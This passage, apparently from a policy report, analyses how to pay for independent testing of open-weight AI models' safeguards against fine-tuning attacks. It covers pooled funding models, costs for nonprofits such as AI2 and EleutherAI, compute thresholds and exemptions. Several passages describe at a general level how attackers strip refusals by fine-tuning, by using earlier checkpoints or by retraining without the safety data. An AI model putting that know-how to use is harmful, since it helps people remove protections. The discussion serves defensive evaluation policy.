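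The researchers left 240 plants under this system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

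The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when the colleges took their own readings, 59% were over the limit. Auditors put 73% of their readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-style audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

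Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference, to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

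### How much of the effect came from the pool

This experiment doesn't show how much pooled payment achieved by itself, because every plant in the treatment group also got random assignment and rechecks. To isolate the effect of pooling, the researchers would have needed a group of plants where only the source of the auditor's pay changed, but they considered the sample too small to split that way. They also paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, which may have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

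There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at the treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations. But the bonus began at all the treated plants at once, so another change at the same time could explain the increase. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if a pool paid for the audit. By the same reasoning, a pool for AI testing that let developers pick their certifiers might achieve very little.

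The experiment also did not test whether an industry would pay into such a pool. The researchers raised the money for the study themselves, so the plants had no chance to withhold contributions or try to control a fund.

A result without penalties might not change what developers do. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it usually moved towards doing so when readings were more than ten times the limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a second report on the project, describes a separate part of the experiment that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. In preliminary results, the inspectors cited more violations, but penalties remained unlikely and the plants didn't significantly reduce their pollution.

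Rechecks would be harder to copy, because the colleges only had to measure the same chimney or drain again, whereas a second certifier would have to repeat the whole search for a weakness. But the pool would need to recheck only passes, since anyone can confirm a fail by rerunning the attack that worked. The pool could also reward accuracy by holding back part of the certifier's fee for a year and paying it only if no outsider had broken the safeguard within the certified attack budget.

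### Two industries that pay together

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and securities brokers and dealers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, must approve both the levy and the budget, and the levy can't exceed the expenses that the law allows the board to recover (SEC, 2024). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* puts the 2026 levy at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million.

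Each listed company's share of the levy depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its share is overdue, so companies have little choice about paying. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, says the levy "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). This funding protects the board from the companies but leaves it dependent on the government. The 2026 levy is 18.4% lower than the 2025 levy, and the board expected to lose 47 of its 864 posts.

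The levy pays only for checking auditors. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so this arrangement keeps the conflict of interest that Duflo's team removed. An AI pool could copy this cheaper arrangement: developers would pay for their own campaigns, and the pool would repeat a few of them to check the results. Repeating two broad sweeps a year would cost $1.5 million, about an eighth of the $12 million budget.

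American nuclear operators share the cost of safety inspections through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island and fund through membership dues. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. No law requires operators to join, but the insurer they jointly own expects membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Operators also have a strong interest in each other's safety, since a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to close the others (Joseph Rees, *Hostages of Each Other*, 1994).

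INPO shares its grades with the heads of the other operators but not with the public. Secrecy may encourage plants to be frank with inspectors, but it wouldn't suit a certificate meant to inform people who use a model or could be harmed by its misuse. Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the decisive changes came only after the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

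Open-weight developers share some of this interest, because a major attack using one model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete more directly than the nuclear operators did, most of which had local monopolies. They also have no shared insurer that could require membership for coverage.

### Pooled and donated money in AI

AI companies have pooled money for safety research, but not for certification. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund makes research grants, including grants for better ways to evaluate biological and cyber risks. It relies on donations, so no formula obliges the companies to pay again. The pool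 described above would cost $12 million a year, so $10 million would run it for ten months.

Independent donors have given much more. METR's *Updates* confirm CNBC's figure of around $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which draws on METR's tax filing for 2024, lists contributions of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million that year. The growth may be smaller than it looks, because donors can spread a commitment over several years.

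Much of METR's early money came through The Audacious Project. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. METR's current list of supporters includes individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also includes Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool money from many donors. The list doesn't show how much of the $71 million each supporter committed. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which is stricter than refusing money from the companies themselves.

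METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is probably the closest example in AI so far of the kind of testing a pool would buy. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single project, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A certifier could use similar terms, as long as developers couldn't keep a safeguard's failure confidential.

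At the earlier prices, $71 million would buy 92 broad sweeps or 36 deep campaigns, but METR intends the money for other work, such as studying autonomous AI and investigating incidents. Other grants vary widely in size. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving in October 2026, while Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on AI manipulation. Neither of the smaller grants would pay for a broad sweep. Donations let an evaluator avoid depending on money from those it evaluates, but an evaluator that relies on a single large donor still has to consider what that donor wants.

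### Members who leave and members who dominate

Developers can read a voluntary pool's published results without contributing, so each has a reason to let others pay. In the invented industry, if one of the two closed-model companies left the revenue-based pool, everyone else's levy would rise by 77%. The other closed-model company would then pay $9.2 million of the $12 million. It could close the pool by leaving too, which would give it great influence even without a vote.

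The administrator could cap each member's share. With a cap of 25%, the two closed-model companies would pay $3 million each. But the large open-weight companies would pay $1.3 million instead of $348,000, and some might leave. Contributions paid several years in advance would weaken the threat to quit, and a compulsory levy would remove most of it. Whatever the formula, people who work for contributors should not help choose the certifiers or the attacks.

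American antitrust law gives another reason for that rule. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in a case about its boiler safety code. An employee of a leading manufacturer, who was also an officer of one of the society's committees, had helped arrange a letter that cast doubt on the safety of a smaller rival's product. A pool whose members chose the attacks on a competitor's model could face similar liability.

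Developers can probably pay jointly for tests with fairly little legal risk if the results don't bind anyone. They would take a bigger risk if they agreed to delay untested models or pressed cloud companies not to host them, because that could look like an agreement to keep rivals out. But those steps would also give a voluntary pool some force. A law that set the levy and the consequences of failing a test would avoid much of this difficulty.

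### Trading antitrust protection for tested releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes using antitrust protection as the incentive to take part. It reports that leading American developers are asking Congress for a safe harbour, a legal provision that would let them cooperate against security threats such as the theft and copying of their models. Under the proposal, any developer that claimed this protection would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

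Making the protection conditional on the tests would help reduce free riding, because a developer that refused them would lose a benefit it wants. A published schedule would also let certifiers reserve staff and processors in advance, which they can rarely do now. A pool would be a natural way to pay, since the developers claiming the protection would already be a defined group with a shared interest in keeping it.

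But the schedule would put pressure on the certifier, because a failed evaluation would delay a release the developer had promised and the government wanted. The trade would increase the number of capable models in circulation, so it makes sense only if the evaluations can stop a release. Since refusals rarely survive fine-tuning, a pass would have to mean that the model isn't too dangerous even without them.

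The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would qualify, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone trying to copy the developer's best technology. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. An American release that beat them would therefore be close in capability to the best closed models, and the case for a deep campaign is strongest for models at that level.

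### Developers outside the pool

An American pool would miss many of the models people use. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on the platform in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. As with voluntary fees, attackers could pick a model whose developer hadn't joined.

The pool could test a foreign model once the weights were public, but the results would come too late to affect the release, and members would be paying to test a competitor's model.

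A government could instead extend the levy to companies that run open-weight models for customers. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer Chinese models on their own servers. Charging these hosts would raise money from the use of foreign models even if the developers never paid, and the hosts might press developers to submit models before release. The levy would raise nothing from people who run the weights on their own machines, as a careful attacker would.

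## The burden on academic and nonprofit releasers

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and EleutherAI are both American nonprofits that release language models, but AI2 is much larger. It spent $145.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, has annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, according to undated figures in Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*. A certification fee that is a very small share of AI2's spending could therefore take a large part of EleutherAI's revenue.

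AI2 and EleutherAI both publish much more than finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. AI2 released them with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). EleutherAI did something similar in 2023 with Pythia, a suite of 16 small models with 154 checkpoints each. It also helped publish the models, data and filtering code from *Deep Ignorance*. On November 30, 2026, AI2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, partly because language models have changed so much since Pythia.

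The closest public equivalent is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in 2025. They trained its larger, 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer. Ettinger and colleagues count Apertus among the few fully open models.

### Where the money comes from

AI2's revenue grew from $53 million in 2021 to $205.8 million in 2024, when 99% of it came from donations and grants. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of AI2's founder, Paul Allen. In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing unnamed sources, that the foundation was replacing its overall annual grant with funding for individual proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over new open models. The foundation replied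 that AI2's work and mission hadn't changed and that its own strategies were still under development. A later GeekWire article described the switch to funding individual proposals as having already happened.

AI2's chief executive also left that month, and he and several colleagues, including a co-leader of the Olmo project, then joined Microsoft. The chair of AI2's board told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." He also said that all programmes for 2026 were fully funded. In May the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said in an interview published by AI2 that open models remained fundamental to its work.

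Much of that work now depends on a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science. The National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million in money and infrastructure, according to Jon Peddie Research. That averages about $30 million a year, though AI2 can't use the infrastructure to pay certifiers.

AI2's total budget overstates what it could spend on certification. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) describes a gift of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a climate model. AI2 presumably couldn't use that gift to test a language model. If its main funder pays only for specific proposals, AI2 will have to include certification in each one, possibly years before it knows which models it will release.

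EleutherAI has even less room in its budget. In 2023 TechCrunch named Hugging Face, Stability AI and Canva among the group's backers, and *Deep Ignorance* relied on donated and publicly funded processors.

### Certification compared with training

The next table compares the cost of certifying four models with the cost of training them, at $4.50 per GPU-hour. AI2 used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days to train and evaluate the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, or 1.38 million GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b. The other two training costs come from the usual formula at 40% utilisation, plus the memory-saving overhead for *Deep Ignorance*. The certification costs come from applying the earlier method to each model's size, and the percentages are shares of training cost.

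| Model | Training | Basic screen | Broad sweep | Deep campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model, 6.9 billion parameters | $100,000 | $70,000 (70%) | $480,000 (480%) | $1.9 million (1,900%) |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | $6.2 million | $72,000 (1.2%) | $600,000 (10%) | $1.9 million (31%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | $9.5 million | $74,000 (0.8%) | $500,000 (5%) | $1.9 million (20%) |
| Apertus, 70 billion | $20 million | $74,000 (0.4%) | $760,000 (4%) | $2.7 million (13%) |

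A broad sweep would cost nearly five times as much as training the *Deep Ignorance* model, because roughly $450,000 of any sweep goes on staff, experts, evaluation and overhead, and those costs hardly change with model size. A flat fee would also cost more relative to training for small models. At the $884,000 in the earlier fee example, EleutherAI would pay almost nine times its training cost, while OpenAI would pay 9% of its own.

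The results are similar when costs are compared with annual budgets. One sweep would cost 17% of EleutherAI's revenue and 0.4% of AI2's 2024 spending. A deep campaign would cost more than two-thirds of EleutherAI's revenue and 1.3% of AI2's spending.

Cheaper GPU time makes these ratios worse. Ettinger and colleagues price the Olmo training at $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $2.75 million. At that rate the sweep would still cost about $520,000, or 19% of the training cost, because wages don't fall when GPU time gets cheaper.

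The ratio also depends on how much of the work counts as training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) add up all the H100 time AI2 used for Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. The final runs for both sizes took 1.49 million GPU-hours, while experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million. All of that time would cost $37.5 million at $4.50 an hour, so one sweep of the 32-billion-parameter model would add only 1.6%. This is probably the fairer comparison for an organisation deciding whether it can afford a project, but the project produced many models and the sweep covers only one.

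### When one release contains fourteen models

The Olmo 3 release includes 14 finished models. Two are base models, which AI2 hasn't trained to follow instructions, and five are Think or Instruct versions. The other seven are research models that AI2 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the smaller base model. Ten of the 14 have 7 billion parameters and four have 32 billion.

Screening every one separately would cost about $1 million. Sweeping every one would cost $7.2 million, more than the $6.7 million cost of the final training runs.

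Certifying variants is especially burdensome because it can cost more than making them. Once the shared base existed, producing the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model took 7,128 GPU-hours, or $32,000. The basic screen alone would cost more than twice that. A laboratory that had to pay for a screen every time would have good reason to publish fewer variants, even though much of their scientific value comes from comparing them.

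A certifier could avoid most of the repetition by running a full sweep on one model of each size, then trying the 40 most promising long attacks on each of the others. Certifying the whole Olmo 3 family this way would cost about $1.6 million, including a person-month of work per extra model. That estimate assumes that an attack that works on one model is likely to work on related models, which the certifier would need to check on a few of them.

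AI2 has released more than 100 models in one year, according to a Microsoft executive quoted by GeekWire. A basic screen for 100 models the size of the smaller Olmo would cost $7 million, nearly 5% of AI2's 2024 spending, and sweeps would cost $48 million. But many of its releases wouldn't need either. AI2's 2026 list includes models that control robots and predict how objects move, so testing them for refusals would make little sense.

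Intermediate checkpoints increase the count much faster. Pythia has 2,464 of them, and screening them all at $70,000 each would cost $172 million, or 62 years of EleutherAI's revenue. A sensible certifier wouldn't screen them all, but it couldn't ignore them either, because an attacker will use the weakest version available.

The number of checkpoints that need testing depends on the safeguard. If developers filter the data before training starts, every checkpoint lacks the same material, and the last one is probably the most capable. The certifier could run a full sweep of attacks on that checkpoint and try only its best attack on a sample of the others. For a model of Olmo's size, one long fine-tuning run costs about $380 in computing, so attacking 100 checkpoints this way would cost about $38,000 before evaluation. If developers add a safeguard after training, the earlier checkpoints don't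 have it. Publishing them gives attackers an unprotected copy, so certifying the finished model would mean very little.

### What published data and code change

A certifier usually has to rely on a developer's description of the training data, but it can inspect the data for AI2's models directly. To check a claim that the data contained no dangerous biology, the certifier could run a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* on the 150-billion-token sample that AI2 publishes. At the rate that paper reports, this would take about 790 GPU-hours and cost $3,500. Filtering all 6 trillion tokens would take 31,000 GPU-hours and cost $141,000, although a keyword search alone needs no GPUs and would be much cheaper.

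A search of the data can disprove a claim quickly. If the certifier finds the forbidden papers, it doesn't need to spend $600,000 on attacks. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because a filter can miss documents and a model can work some things out from harmless ones.

Published training code also saves engineers from writing their own. If it cut one person-month from the sweep, it would save about $30,000, or 5%. AI2's reinforcement learning software, which anyone can use, could save more. A certifier that adapted it would avoid part of the $880,000 cost of building its own system and tests. The saving would also apply when the certifier tested models from profitable companies, which strengthens the case for helping AI2 with its own bills.

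Attackers get the same material, so they can avoid a finished model's refusals by starting from an earlier version, as with the 8-billion-parameter models discussed earlier. AI2 also publishes the data used to turn that version into an assistant, so an attacker could repeat the last part of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's training, without the safety examples, for about $32,000. A certificate for that model's refusals would therefore be worth very little to the public.

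Open data does less damage to a filtered model because the attacker still has to find what the filter removed. But publishing a list of the removed documents would show attackers what to look for. One collection used to build the *Deep Ignorance* filter is available only to researchers who register. EleutherAI or AI2 could likewise publish the filtering method but show the removed documents only to approved certifiers.

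### Whether current laws would reach them

No law discussed here should be read as requiring developers to certify that a model resists fine-tuning. Several use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and the four models fall well below the two best-known thresholds. The table estimates their compute as before, using 6.1 trillion training tokens for Olmo and 40% utilisation for gpt-oss.

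| Model | Training operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of New York's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Regulators presume this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find, even if they publish the weights under an open licence.

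Below that level, developers who release a model under a free and open licence don't have to prepare the technical documents that others must give to regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Olmo 3 would probably have these lighter duties in Europe, since both sizes exceed 10^23 operations, the Commission's guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model. The *Deep Ignorance* models fall below that guideline. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, but AI2 might struggle to use that exclusion because it invites anyone to build on its models.

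The EU's voluntary Code of Practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A developer could use a test campaign to support its risk assessment, but that doesn't mean it needs a certifier's approval.

New York's RAISE Act is further from applying to AI2 or EleutherAI. It concerns models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the amended version places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties are mainly to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill legislators passed in 2025 also excluded universities doing academic research, but neither nonprofit is a university.

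Whether Illinois SB 315 would apply to academic and nonprofit releasers depends on how it defines a covered developer. A compute threshold would have to be about 85 times lower than New York's to include Olmo 3, and more than 4,000 times lower to include *Deep Ignorance*. Requiring developers to hire an auditor would differ from requiring certification, because an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety plan without attacking the model.

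How a law counts compute could matter more than the threshold itself. If all 8.34 million GPU-hours of Olmo 3's development had run at 40% utilisation, they would total 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the EU threshold. Most of those hours went to experiments and other models, so they shouldn't count towards one model's training. But a legal definition that included them could subject a nonprofit to rules written for the largest companies.

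### The case for an exemption

The best argument for exempting small releasers is that their models add little to what attackers already have. Ettinger and colleagues report that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B scores 67.3% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, compared with 57.5% for Olmo 3.1 Think. A criminal who wanted help with science would probably choose Qwen. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a departing Olmo researcher calls the Olmo models "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of the same size. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are weaker than Olmo.

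This argument depends on the model's capabilities, not on its developer being a nonprofit, so it would also justify exempting an equally weak model from a company. It could also stop applying to AI2 if its models become more capable. Olmo 3.1 Think already scores 78.1% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B. AI2's project with the National Science Foundation is meant to produce models that help scientists, and knowledge that helps a virologist may also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

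Supporters of an exemption also point to the research that open models make possible. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 258 papers that needed access to a model's weights. They identified eight ways researchers use models. Five require the weights, and two others mostly depend on them. Nearly 90% of the papers had at least one academic author, though academics also publish more than companies do.

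That is good evidence for open weights in general, but weaker evidence for exempting nonprofits. Miller and colleagues sampled eight popular model families, and none came from AI2 or EleutherAI. Most came from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. AI2 and EleutherAI also release training data and checkpoints, whose value the study didn't measure. AI2 says outsiders have used its releases to trace where a model's reasoning comes from and to find gaps in its medical knowledge, work that would be difficult with weights alone.

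*Deep Ignorance* shows how a strict certification requirement could hinder research. O'Brien's team published the unfiltered comparison model alongside the filtered ones. That model has no safeguard to certify, so a rule that allowed only certified releases would have kept it private. Other researchers would then have found it much harder to check the best available evidence for a safeguard that resists fine-tuning.

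However, a developer's good intentions don't protect the people its model could harm. The project's licence, tax status and purpose won't restrain an attacker, and a nonprofit may have fewer staff to notice a problem before release. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should base open release on demonstrated safety, regardless of their ideology or commercial interests. That principle rules out a blanket exemption for nonprofits.

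The two positions are compatible if exempt releasers must still have their models tested but don't have to pay for it. A nonprofit's lack of money is a good reason for someone else to pay, but it has no bearing on whether its model is dangerous.

### Choosing who gets relief

Revenue is easy to measure, but legislators would have to define it. AI2 reported $205.8 million of revenue in 2024, so a law that exempted developers with less than $100 million would charge it like a large company, even though almost all of that revenue was donations. ProPublica's more detailed figures for 2022 show that AI2 earned only $119,000 in royalties that year. Counting only sales would exempt AI2 and EleutherAI, but also a rich start-up that hadn't sold anything yet.

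Relief for nonprofits and universities would reach the intended organisations until companies began publishing through friendly nonprofits. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much corporate support a nonprofit could accept before losing its relief. Nvidia's contribution to AI2, for example, is not improper, but Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models.

Training compute separates these models badly, although it looks more objective. The Swiss universities used about twice as much to train Apertus as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, so any threshold that made OpenAI pay for gpt-oss would make the universities pay for Apertus too. Compute is also a poor guide to danger. Apertus used about five times as much as Olmo 3, but its 70-billion-parameter version scored 27.9% on GPQA, close to the 25% that guessing would give. The comparison is a little unfair because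 Olmo 3.1 Think reasons at length before answering and Apertus doesn't, but an attacker would still prefer the Olmo model because it is more capable.

Measured capability is the best basis for exemptions because a model's capability is the reason to test it. A model that remains clearly weaker than existing open-weight models, even after someone removes its refusals, could skip the expensive stages whoever made it. But somebody must pay for the measurement. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the worst-case capability test described earlier would cost about $136,000, which is 5% of EleutherAI's revenue.

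### Four ways to help the same nonprofit

The small nonprofit in the earlier fee example has a 7-billion-parameter model and $5 million a year in grants. If it also published two variants, a full sweep of the main model and shorter tests of the variants would cost $556,000. The table shows what the nonprofit would then pay under each kind of relief.

| Arrangement | Nonprofit pays | Share of its budget | Who pays the rest |
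|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | $556,000 | 11% | Nobody |
| Full fee waiver | $0 | 0% | Other releasers |
| Free basic screen | $486,000 | 10% | Government |
| Free worst-case capability test | $0, or $420,000 if it continues to a sweep | 0% or 8% | Government |
| Pool with a levy on training compute | $7,000 to $102,000 | 0.1% to 2% | Other members |

A full waiver would meet the nonprofit's needs, but the two companies in that example would each pay about 26% more, and the nonprofit would have no reason to limit the number of variants it submitted. A certifier could instead cap the fee at 1% of the nonprofit's budget. The nonprofit would then pay $50,000, enough to make it consider which models need a certificate.

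The free basic screen is the least useful. It saves the nonprofit only $70,000, and it tests only refusals, which will probably fail.

Pooled payment costs the nonprofit little if the large closed-model companies contribute, and about $102,000 if they don't. But the pool described earlier could pay for sweeps of only eight of 28 model families. If the administrator chose the most capable models, it would rarely pick the nonprofit's, so the nonprofit could contribute every year and never receive a certificate. The pool would need to reserve one or two sweeps for small releasers with promising safeguards, since a successful safeguard could help every other member.

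The free capability test suits most nonprofits better. If their models are weaker than what attackers can already download, they can publish that result and stop there, without claiming a safeguard they haven't tested. Research models released without safeguards, like the unfiltered one from *Deep Ignorance*, could do the same. Testing one model a year for each of the 12 nonprofits in the invented industry would cost about $1.6 million, a fifth of the £6 million share of AISI's budget assumed earlier. A nonprofit whose model comes close to a dangerous level would need a sweep or a deep campaign as much as any company would, and a capped fee would let it afford one.
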